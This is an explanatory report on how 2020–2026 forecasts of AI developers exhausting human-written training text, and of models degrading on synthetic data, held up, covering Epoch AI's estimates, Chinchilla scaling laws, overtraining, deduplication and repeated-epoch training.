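# How forecasts of AI running out of training data and degrading on synthetic data turned out, 2020 to 2026

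## What was forecast, and how such forecasts can be scored

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting, over and over, what comes next in an enormous body of existing writing. Much of that writing comes from the web. People have only written so much, and from 2020 on a number of researchers, company founders and journalists forecast trouble with the supply. Some expected developers to run out of human-written text. Others expected text written by AI to seep into the training data and make later models worse, or doubted that such text could ever stand in for the human kind. Seven of these forecasts were definite enough to check, at least in part:

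- 2022: Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026.
- June 2024: Epoch AI forecast that developers would use up all public human text between 2026 and 2032.
- December 2024: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, declared "peak data" and the coming end of pretraining.
- 2023 onward: researchers predicted that models trained on the output of earlier models would collapse.
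- 2024: theorists predicted that even a small share of synthetic data would stop progress.
- Early 2020s onward: commentators predicted that AI text would take over the web and spoil it for training.
- Early 2020s onward: forecasters disagreed about how far synthetic data could replace human text.

### Tokens, pretraining and epochs

The forecasts about supply measure text in tokens. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a token as a short chunk of text that can be a common word, part of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate about 0.8 English words per token, so a 100,000-word novel is roughly 125,000 tokens.

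Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge corpus. Later stages, called post-training, use chosen examples and human ratings to make the model helpful and safe. People who talk about running out of data nearly always mean pretraining data.

Training-set size is the number of tokens a developer trains a model on, which can mean either all the tokens processed or only the distinct ones. A developer who trains for four epochs, or full passes, on a corpus of one trillion tokens processes four trillion tokens, but only one trillion are distinct. Anyone comparing training-set size with the stock of text, the estimated amount of usable human writing in existence, has to specify which count they are using. Forecasters also use an effective stock, which adjusts the raw amount for quality and for the gain from repeated passes.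 The exhaustion date is the year in which the largest training set is forecast to equal the stock.

### The 2022 scaling law

Much of the worry about supply rests on a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They summarised the results in one equation:

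L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because human text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from limited data. A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers fit to the results.

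If the supply of text stops growing, D stays fixed. A developer can still shrink the size term by enlarging the model, but the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^b, and the idea of a data wall rests on that limit.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to trade model size against data. The best split, called compute-optimal, is the point where a 1% larger model would help as much as 1% more data. Since a and b are nearly equal, N and D should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 70 billion × 20 = 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues built that model, named it Chinchilla, and compared it with DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The two took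 about the same computation to train. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions on academic subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

The 2022 scaling law implied that developers would need more training text as computation grew than a 2020 law had suggested. Under the 2020 law, developers with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger, while under the 2022 law they should increase both about 3.2 times. For a hundredfold increase in computation, developers would need about three times as much text under the 2020 law and ten times as much under the 2022 law. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with one trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters would need 216.2 trillion.

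The constants need a warning. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, recovered much of the original data from the published plots, fitted the equation again and found that the 2022 constants matched the data poorly. They also clashed with the 20-token rule. For Gopher's budget the original fit favoured a model of 40 billion parameters, which works out at about 60 tokens per parameter. The corrected version is

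L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it gives the following losses, the last two rows of which concern overtraining:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Error from limited size | Error from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |
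| Chinchilla's size, far more data | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.93 |
| Same computation as the row above, split by the 20-token rule | 230 billion | 4.6 trillion | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.92 |

With the original constants, Chinchilla's error from limited data is about 0.16, twice the corrected value. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that *chinchilla's wild implications*, a widely read blog post that spread the idea of "running out of data", used the original constants. The post therefore made the shortage look more serious than it does under the corrected fit.

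The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also not fixed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), the full paper on the same replication, cites work in which the optimal ratio was lower when the data was better. Every run behind the 2022 law used less than one epoch, so the law alone can't be used to predict what happens when a developer runs short of new text and starts repeating old text.

### Overtraining

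The 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only in that sense. Developers also pay for inference, which means running the finished model for users. Inference takes about 2 operations per parameter for every token, so a model half the size needs half the compute for as long as it is used. This gives developers a reason to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal.

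Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out a case. A developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects users to run 2 trillion tokens through it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer, until it reaches the same quality, saves about 2.4 × 10^22 operations at inference and costs about 0.7 × 10^22 more in training. The net saving is 17% of all the computation. (The exact percentage depends on the original 2022 constants. The direction does not.)

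The last two rows of the table show the same pattern at a larger scale. By the corrected formula, a model with 230 billion parameters has a loss about 0.01 lower than the overtrained one, but each token it produces costs more than three times as much. Few companies with many users would accept that tradeoff. Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B, which is the same size as Chinchilla, on 15 trillion tokens, and *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts the training data for the smaller OLMo-7B at 17.5 times the compute-optimal amount.

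The formula is less reliable at extreme ratios of tokens to parameters. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that extra data kept helping throughout that range, but the gains at extreme ratios were smaller than a law fitted at ordinary ratios predicts. Overtraining brings exhaustion forward because it uses up text faster than the 20-token rule would. Developers overtrain to reduce costs, regardless of how much text exists.

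### Four kinds of synthetic data

Synthetic data is training data that a model or program produced. The term covers at least four different things, and much of the argument about it arises because people mean different ones.

Raw model output is text sampled from a model and used as it comes. Nothing anchors it to a source, and nobody checks it.

Rephrased data is human-written text that a model has rewritten, so most of its facts still come from the human author. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite web pages as clear, Wikipedia-style prose or as questions and answers. A developer can rewrite each page several times. In the experiments in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the average original had 1,243 tokens and the average rewrite had 708, so each round of rewriting added a little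 over half as many tokens as the originals contained.

Kang and colleagues produced textbook-style data by drawing keywords at random from web text and prompting a model to write chapters or tutorials on them, with explanations, examples and sometimes exercises. This kind of data has no source document, so its content comes from what the model has already learned, including anything it learned incorrectly.

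Checked output is tested before anyone trains on it. For example, a model might write fifty solutions to a programming problem, and a program then runs them all and keeps the ones that work. The check adds information the model did not have, namely which of its answers were right. Such checks are only possible where a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one, as in much of mathematics and coding.

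Model collapse is the degradation of models trained on the output of earlier models. Definitions differ, particularly on whether the damage must build up over several generations of models or can appear after one. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models and looked for collapse after a single round of such training. They saw no degradation with rephrased text, but mixtures containing textbook-style text showed patterns that collapse theory predicts. A forecast about "synthetic data" may therefore be right about one kind and wrong about another.

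### Marking a forecast

Most forecasts of this sort combine several claims. They usually include a quantity or a date, such as the year training data runs out. They also include conditions, for instance that developers keep training compute-optimally, or that they discard the human data as each new model arrives. Finally, they include a consequence, typically that models stop improving or get worse. Because these claims can turn out differently, it is fairest to mark each one separately as right, wrong, not yet due, or untestable because its condition never held.

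Suppose someone had forecast that, if developers kept to the 20-token rule, the largest training set would equal the stock of text by 2025 and progress would then stall. If developers overtrained instead, the condition was not met, so the date can't be tested. If they kept to the rule, ran out on schedule and still went on building better models, the forecast was right about the date but wrong about the consequence, and a single verdict on the whole forecast would leave out one of those results.

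The mark "untestable" is lenient and easy to abuse, since almost any miss can be explained away by a condition that someone thinks of later. Only conditions that the forecaster stated at the time should count. A forecast that developers will run out of data between 2026 and 2032 is not yet due in December 2026, although it would already have failed if they had run out in 2025. A forecaster who gives an 80% interval expects to miss one time in five, so a single miss is weak evidence of a bad method.

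### The missing token counts

The main limit on any audit is that the leading closed laboratories, which keep their models' weights private, no longer publish training-set sizes. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues could list the token counts of five large models from several companies next to Chinchilla's. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that training data had become one of the subjects on which companies disclose least. The companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of that fall may reflect a change in the questions.

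European law has been of limited help. The EU's AI Act obliges developers to publish a summary of their training data, but under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers need only tick one of three size ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both give that range. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compared eleven such filings and found six in the top range, including one for SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only three billion parameters. Because the range has no upper limit, it covers a model trained on 11 trillion tokens as well as one trained on 300 trillion, which is Villalobos and colleagues' estimate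 of the entire effective stock.

The filings also add all sources together, so they do not separate human text from synthetic text. OpenAI confirms that it used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra but does not say what share of the data they produced. Many developers have filed no summary that outsiders can find. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, had located 80 summaries by early December 2026 and listed 46 models that appeared to need one but had none.

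Some developers still publish the size of their training sets. The technical report for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, according to Maynard. The largest training set in the world must be at least as large as any such published figure. Only outside estimates exist for the leading closed models, so any forecast's score that depends on those estimates is less certain.

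## The 2022 forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026

### Why few people worried in 2020

In 2020 researchers had a good reason to think that the supply of text would last. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and measured how the loss fell as they added parameters, data or computation. They found that as the amount of computation C increased, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27, and they wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

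Under the 2020 fit, models needed so little data that the supply of text hardly mattered. With a training budget of 10,000 petaflop/s-days, somewhat more than Chinchilla used, a model would need a few hundred billion tokens. Under the 2022 rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it would need about 1.7 trillion for the same budget.

Kaplan and colleagues did conclude that their scaling law had to break down at larger scales. Their fit had the loss falling as C^-0.050 when computation, C, was used efficiently. But the amount of training data grew so slowly with computation that the data alone would let the loss fall only as about C^-0.03. The two curves met near a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, so the law had to fail there or earlier. The researchers conjectured that a model at that point might already have extracted all the reliable information in natural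 language, in which case more text would stop helping before developers ran out of it.

In July 2022 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, published *chinchilla's wild implications* on the forum LessWrong and argued that training data would soon become the bottleneck for large language models. The 2022 scaling law made this plausible. With its original constants, limited data added about 0.25 to Gopher's loss and limited size added about 0.05, so unlimited text could have lowered the loss about five times as much as unlimited parameters. The corrected constants roughly halve that advantage.

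### Demand, supply and the crossing point

Epoch AI had been collecting figures on training sets, so it could try to estimate when data would become a bottleneck. In October 2022, Villalobos and colleagues published the first version of *Will we run out of data?*, whose method and numbers differ from those of the 2024 version. They projected how much text developers would want, estimated how much existed, and looked for the year when demand would reach supply.

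"Will We Run Out of Data?" projected demand for training data in two ways. The first extended the historical trend, in which the largest language training sets had doubled every 15.8 months, or grown by about 70% a year. The researchers distrusted this trend because an unusually fast rise in computation had driven it. So they also projected how much computation developers would be able to afford and used the 2022 scaling law to calculate the compute-optimal amount of data for each year.

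Supply was harder. For high-quality text they made separate estimates for three kinds of writing:

- books: 0.62 to 1.8 trillion words, from guesses at how many exist in digital form, at 100,000 words each
- scientific papers: 0.6 to 1 trillion words, the top figure being about 170 million papers at 6,000 words each
- computer code: 0.32 to 4.2 trillion "words", from the size of public code archives, less the space that stored revision histories take up

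"Will we run out of data?" estimated the stock of high-quality text by adding up the words in books, papers and code, then scaling up the total. It assumed that these sources made up 30% to 50% of all high-quality data, as they did in the training sets of the day. This gave a stock of about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion, growing by 4% a year.

The forecast later failed at the scaling-up step. Villalobos and colleagues estimated all other high-quality text, including selected web pages, as a fixed multiple of the books, papers and code, so the amount of text on the web did not affect the estimate. In the same appendix, they estimated that Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, adds between 8.3 and 44 trillion words a year. By their figures, one year of crawling could add as much text as the whole high-quality stock, but they counted that text in a separate,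 low-quality stock.

The crossing dates came out as follows, in decimal years, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Stock | Demand from the historical trend | Demand from projected computation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.75) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) | Due |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) | Not yet due |
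| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032 to 2049.8) | Not yet due |

When demand for text grows by 70% a year and supply by 4%, doubling the stock delays the date when demand exceeds supply by only about 17 months. This helps to explain how a forecaster can be badly wrong about the amount of text and still get the year nearly right.

The headline figures imply a date more than a year later than the median in the table. A training set of 2 trillion words in late 2022, doubling every 15.8 months, would not reach the stock of high-quality text until late 2025.

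### Which date did they forecast?

People have quoted this forecast with at least three different dates. The paper's conclusion predicts that high-quality language data will be exhausted "by 2026". Epoch AI's November 2022 summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), gives the date as "before 2026". In 2024, Epoch AI described the same work as a prediction that developers would have fully used the data by 2024.

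These wordings are compatible. The medians fall in 2024 and both 90% intervals end during 2025, so "before 2026" is close to the late end of the forecast range. Taking 2026 as the central estimate puts the date about a year and a half too late. Fortune (2024) wrote of a "2026 cutoff", which also suggests a more abrupt change than two trend lines crossing. By then the forecasters had revised their own estimate. In April 2024 Semafor reported that Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, still included the possibility that companies would run out of text within months, while Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, expected enough public data for another five or six years.

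The paper's conclusion has low-quality text running out between 2030 and 2040, but its summary gives 2030 to 2050, which fits the table better. These estimates were rough, partly because one input, the number of words on indexed websites, ranged from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The authors had spent less time on images and suggested treating their estimates of image stocks as lower bounds.

Villalobos and colleagues were much more cautious about the consequences than the headline suggests. They assumed that trends in the use and production of data would continue and that nobody would make major advances in data efficiency, and they called these assumptions "unrealistic". Because unlabelled data had never been scarce before, they thought easy improvements probably remained, such as using learned measures of quality to pick out good text from low-quality sources. They put the chance that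 a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040 at about 20%. That figure is the geometric mean of estimates from some members of the team, not an output of the model.

### How the forecast held up

To compare the stock with published training sets, it has to be in tokens. At 0.8 words per token, 9 trillion words is about 11 trillion tokens, and the upper bound of 17 trillion words is about 21 trillion tokens. (The true figures would be a little higher, because code takes more tokens per "word" than prose.)

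By a simple count of training tokens, the forecast date held up well. Meta passed the central figure almost exactly on the median date, when it released the largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this model was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen team passed the upper bound in 2025 with a training set of about 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

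The 2022 forecast was based on an estimated stock of distinct text written by people, mainly in English. Llama 3.1's training data fits that description fairly well. About 8% of its tokens were in other languages, and excluding them leaves about 14.4 trillion. Another 17% were code, which the 2022 stock also included. Meta removed near-duplicate documents across the whole dataset, but did not publish how often the model saw each remaining document.

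Qwen3 is a much weaker case. Its training set covered 119 languages and dialects and included trillions of tokens generated by earlier Qwen models. Trillions more came from PDF documents, which the team converted to text with a model that reads images. These documents are human writing, but mostly not the kind of web text that other developers were collecting. The human-written English part may well not have exceeded 21 trillion tokens, but nobody outside Alibaba can tell because the report doesn't include the share of English.

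More recently, the developer Arcee drew the training data for Trinity Large from a mix of 20 trillion tokens, of which over 8 trillion were synthetic, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). That leaves at most 12 trillion tokens of other text, close to the central estimate of the 2022 stock. But Arcee is far smaller than Meta or Alibaba, so its choices are poor evidence about the limits of supply.

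Duplicate text is a bigger problem than language. Common Crawl publishes repeated snapshots of the web, and the same pages turn up in many of them. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) extracted about 36 trillion tokens of English text from 96 snapshots after basic filtering. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens, while removing them across all snapshots left only 4 trillion. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA got a similar 4.4 trillion distinct English tokens, of all quality levels, from 99 snapshots.

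These strict counts fall below the lower bound of the 2022 stock, about 5.8 trillion tokens, so a developer who trained only on distinct English web text from Common Crawl had not reached the predicted crossing. But that developer had little more to collect, since Su and colleagues had already gone through every snapshot from 2013 to mid-2024. The gap between 4.4 trillion tokens and Meta's 15.6 trillion also suggests that Meta either found a great deal of text elsewhere or kept many documents that a stricter process would have removed as duplicates, though its report does not show which.

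The strict count may not be the correct one, because removing duplicates across all snapshots can discard better text than it keeps. Penedo and colleagues expected this step to improve their data, but it barely helped. In a snapshot from 2013, it kept about 31 billion tokens and discarded about 460 billion, and a model trained on the kept text did worse than one trained on a cleaned-up portion of the discarded text. The process had run from the newest snapshot to the oldest, so the text kept from 2013 came mostly from pages that no later crawl had picked up, and these contained more advertisements and keyword lists. The team went back to cleaning each snapshot separately. After further filtering, the finished dataset had 15 trillion English tokens, which exceeds the 2022 stock if near-copies from different years are counted.

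The forecast date was therefore right, with a qualification. Training sets of mostly English text passed the estimated stock in 2024 if measured by the tokens developers report, but no public record shows that they had passed it if only distinct text is counted.

Developers kept scaling up, whatever happened to the supply of good text in 2024. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model that year. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate of about 5 × 10^26 for pretraining at the frontier, some 13 times as much. This growth counts against the popular version of the forecast, in which running out of text meant that progress would stall. It does not refute the 2022 forecast itself, which gave only a 20% chance of a significant slowdown by 2040 and cannot yet be judged on that point.

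Their conditional claim, that data would become the main bottleneck if their assumptions held, is harder to judge because the assumptions did not hold. Researchers found that developers could train on the same text several times with little loss, an advance in data efficiency of the kind the authors had excluded. Since they stated the condition in advance, it is fair to rate the claim as a whole "untestable". But the condition does little to excuse their low estimate of the stock, because most of the web pages that later enlarged the estimate already existed in 2022 and the authors had counted them as low quality.

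### Does quality belong to the source?

The 2022 estimate depended on an assumption, shared by most of the field, that good training text comes from good sources. Developers considered web text alone too poor to train a strong model, and mixed it with books, papers, encyclopedias and selected forum discussions, which they often showed the model several times. Semafor reported that analysts had at first counted only edited text from reputable sources. This slightly overstates the point, because the 2022 stock did include web text, though only in proportion to the rest.

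In June 2023, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) directly tested the assumption that models need text from hand-picked sources, and cited the 2022 forecast as one of the reasons for doing so. Hand-picking sources is slow and each source is small, so if models needed such text, developers would struggle to collect the trillions of tokens that the new scaling law called for.

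They started with raw Common Crawl pages, blocked adult and fraudulent sites, and used a program to extract each page's main text without menus and advertisements. After they also dropped non-English pages, 48% of the documents remained. Simple rules then removed pages with too much repetition, odd lengths or too many symbols, which left 23%. Finally, they removed near-duplicate documents and any passage of more than 50 tokens that appeared word for word elsewhere. In total, the process removed nearly 90% of the original documents and left about five trillion tokens. They deliberately left out Wikipedia and other prized sources so that developers could add them separately.

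The first experiment compared the average accuracy of identical models trained on different datasets, using six language tasks. The main dataset used for comparison was The Pile, a popular collection that is only 18% web text.

| Training data | 1 billion parameters, 27 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web text before filtering | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
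| Web text after filtering | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb (filtered, duplicates removed) | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Models trained on unfiltered web text did worse than those trained on The Pile, as people would have expected, but models trained on the cleaned web text did better. Larger models, with up to about 7 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens of training, matched OpenAI's GPT-3 models of similar size on a wider set of tasks. The team also trained a model on The Pile with its own software, to check that the gain did not simply come from a better training setup.

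The differences are only two or three percentage points, the models were small even for 2023, and the tasks mostly tested short English passages and everyday reasoning. Specialised sources might still be better for training a model for legal work or programming. The Falcon team also kept some curated material. Its later mix of 3.5 trillion tokens was 84% web text and 16% curated material, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023). But even this modest result was enough to undermine the 2022 estimate, because if filtered web pages are about as good as the average curated source, there is no reason to cap them at one or two times the amount of books, papers and code. In 2024, Epoch AI cited this finding as the reason for a fivefold increase in its estimate of the stock of high-quality data.

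Later work made the idea of a fixed stock even harder to defend. Su and colleagues ran two text-extraction programs on the same 13 snapshots of Common Crawl and counted how many tokens a quality classifier rated highly. One program, followed by the usual rules for removing bad pages, yielded 80 billion. The other, without those rules, yielded 127 billion, so changing the software increased the amount of high-quality text by more than half.

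They also found that the best selection of data depends on how long the model will be trained. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens scored 59.0 on MMLU with a small, strictly selected dataset and 53.0 with the full dataset, which was almost six times larger. Training on 15 trillion tokens would have required repeating the small dataset many times, so the researchers used a weighted version of the full one. That model scored 70.3, compared with 65.3 for a Llama 3.1 model of the same size trained for the same length. Nearly a third of the full dataset was rephrased data, so the improvement does not come from looser selection alone.

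### Training on the unfiltered web

Mohri and colleagues asked whether developers need to filter at all. Most earlier comparisons had given each dataset the same limited computation, which favors filtering because training on bad pages leaves less computation for good ones. The Stanford researchers instead asked which dataset gives the lowest loss when text is scarce and the developer can train as large a model as needed for as long as needed.

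The researchers could not do this with the whole web, so they worked at a smaller scale. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl text gathered before 2023, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them, often for many epochs. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept 50.4% of the tokens, the RefinedWeb rules kept 13%, and the strictest filter kept 2.1%. They measured loss on three collections of fairly clean text, so models gained no advantage from learning to predict junk.

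The unfiltered sample was the worst choice when little computation was available, but with enough computation, models of 330 million parameters or more did better on it than on any of the five filtered versions. Larger models reached this point sooner. In most comparisons, the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign that it would ever do better on the unfiltered sample.

The researchers then deliberately added junk. In one test, they shuffled the words within other web documents into random order. When trained long enough, a 330-million-parameter model did better with moderate amounts of this text than without it. Their explanation is that a shuffled document about France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, and a model with spare capacity can learn from that without confusing it with normal writing. The models learned almost nothing from strings of random letters,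 but the harm from these strings shrank as the models grew.

These results do not mean that developers should stop filtering now. With a one-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text needed about one epoch to overtake the RefinedWeb version on the 670-million-token sample, about three epochs at 2 billion tokens and about ten at 10 billion. Larger models need fewer epochs but take more compute to train. Extending the trend to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake the RefinedWeb version at around 10^30 operations. That is about 2,000 times the frontier figure they cite and ten times the level projected for 2030 in one forecast they mention.

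It is also a very long extrapolation. The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample they tested, and it contains a higher proportion of duplicates than a small random sample. All the models had a standard dense design, which uses every parameter for every token, and the experiments covered only pretraining. Many leading models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the researchers warn that such designs may be more sensitive to bad data.

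False statements are a separate worry because a model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will presumably learn it. Mohri and colleagues had a language model check web documents related to exam questions in four subjects, and documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. The check was brief and covered subjects with rare, easily searched keywords. The pool predates 2023, so it probably holds little AI-generated text, and the experiments don't show whether a large model could absorb such text as easily as the rest.

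## The 2024 forecast that all public text would be used up between 2026 and 2032

In June 2024 Epoch AI replaced its 2022 forecast with one that predicted a later date. In the new version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training set to match that stock in about 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

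### From Google's index to 300 trillion tokens

The 2024 forecast started from the size of the web, whereas the 2022 estimate had started from books, papers and code. It used Google's index as a proxy for all the pages that search engines can reach. To estimate the number of pages in the index, Villalobos and colleagues took 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew, looked up how many results Google reported for each, and scaled up. For example, if 1% of ordinary pages contain a word and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

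An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so 250 billion pages hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. Instead of multiplying midpoints, the researchers ran a simulation that varied the uncertain inputs. It gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is not worth training on. Epoch AI's researchers judged from two studies of filtering that developers could use 10% to 40% of it without much loss of performance. They also assumed that training on the good text several times was equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. Using the geometric mean of each range, 510 trillion tokens × 20% × 3.9 comes to about 400 trillion. Epoch AI's summary puts the gain from repetition at two to five times, which gives about 320 trillion. The headline figure of 300 trillion is thus a round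 number that depends on three rough estimates.

By this arithmetic, the 300 trillion figure represents about 100 trillion distinct tokens, each used three or four times in training. Yet Villalobos and colleagues measure training-set size in distinct tokens, so their demand and supply are not in quite the same unit. A fair comparison sets either total tokens processed against 300 trillion or distinct tokens against about 100 trillion.

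Villalobos and colleagues give two reasons for moving the date. The RefinedWeb result on filtered web pages raised their estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Developers can also train on the same text several times without much harm, which added a further factor of two to five. Together these raise the 2022 stock from about 10 trillion tokens to between 100 trillion and 250 trillion.

A thirtyfold increase in the estimated stock of text delayed its projected exhaustion by only four years because the estimate of demand had also risen. Villalobos and colleagues examined about 80 language models published since 2010 and found that training sets had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, compared with 1.7 in the 2022 forecast. At the new rate, training sets grow thirtyfold in 3.9 years. The researchers gave this trend half the weight in their projection and based the other half on how much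 computation developers could probably afford.

Duplicates are a weak point in the supply estimate. The researchers put Common Crawl at 130 trillion tokens by counting distinct web addresses, but different addresses often carry the same text. NVIDIA's strict count, described above, found only 4.4 trillion distinct English tokens there. If English makes up about 45% of the archive, it would hold roughly 10 trillion distinct tokens in all languages, or 8% of the 130 trillion. Applying 8% instead of 20% to the whole indexed web would cut the effective stock to about 150 trillion. That figure is probably too low, since strict removal of duplicates can throw away good text and Google's index may hold fewer copies than Common Crawl. It is still within the forecast's interval, and if training datasets grow 2.4 times a year, halving the stock brings the exhaustion date forward by only about ten months.

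### What repeated text is worth

The allowance for repetition comes from one study, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2023. It covers more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some trained for as many as 1,500 epochs. Before the study, developers had trained most large language models for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against repeating text.

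In one group of runs, the researchers fixed the computation and varied the amount of distinct text. Each run trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens. Reading 44 billion distinct tokens four times gave a final loss only 0.5% higher than reading 178 billion distinct tokens once. A smaller model's scores on 19 language tasks also showed no significant drop with up to about four passes through the text. With 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training.

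Muennighoff and colleagues then adapted the 2022 scaling law to repeated text by replacing D, the number of tokens processed, with a smaller number D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four epochs means R = 3. R* controls how quickly repeated text loses its value, and the experiments put it at about 15. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. With R* = 15, the formula gives these values:

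| Epochs | Equivalent amount of fresh text | Value of the last pass compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × U | 100% |
| 2 | 2.0 × U | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 85% |
| 8 | 6.6 × U | 65% |
| 16 | 10.5 × U | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 × U | 8% |

However many times a developer repeats the text, the benefit never exceeds that of 16 times as much fresh text. Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain at 5, which takes between five and six epochs by this formula, because they thought that going much further would waste too much computation. A developer with computation to spare might disagree, since 16 epochs over 100 trillion distinct tokens would be equivalent to about 1,000 trillion fresh tokens, the top of Epoch AI's interval.

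Muennighoff and colleagues also studied how to use extra computation when the amount of text is fixed. With only 100 million distinct tokens, a standard compute-optimal model would have about 7 million parameters and train on the text for one epoch, or a single pass. Using roughly 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs gave the lowest loss, less than half that of the standard approach, but took about 7,000 times as much computation. In a larger test with 25 billion distinct tokens, a model with 6.3 billion parameters trained for 9.7 epochs did slightly better than one with 8.7 billion trained for 7.1 epochs, using the same amount of computation. When text is scarce, developers therefore do better to increase epochs somewhat faster than parameters.

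In some of these runs, further epochs or parameters eventually made the model worse. The researchers suspected that stronger regularisation, which stops a model from memorising its training data, would prevent this. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They found that the best setting for weight decay, a common regularisation technique, was about 30 times stronger than usual, and that with it the loss kept falling as models grew. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further. They estimated that the full recipe needed about one-fifth as much text as their baseline to reach the same loss. However, they worked with only 200 million tokens, so applying the result to trillions requires a very long extrapolation.

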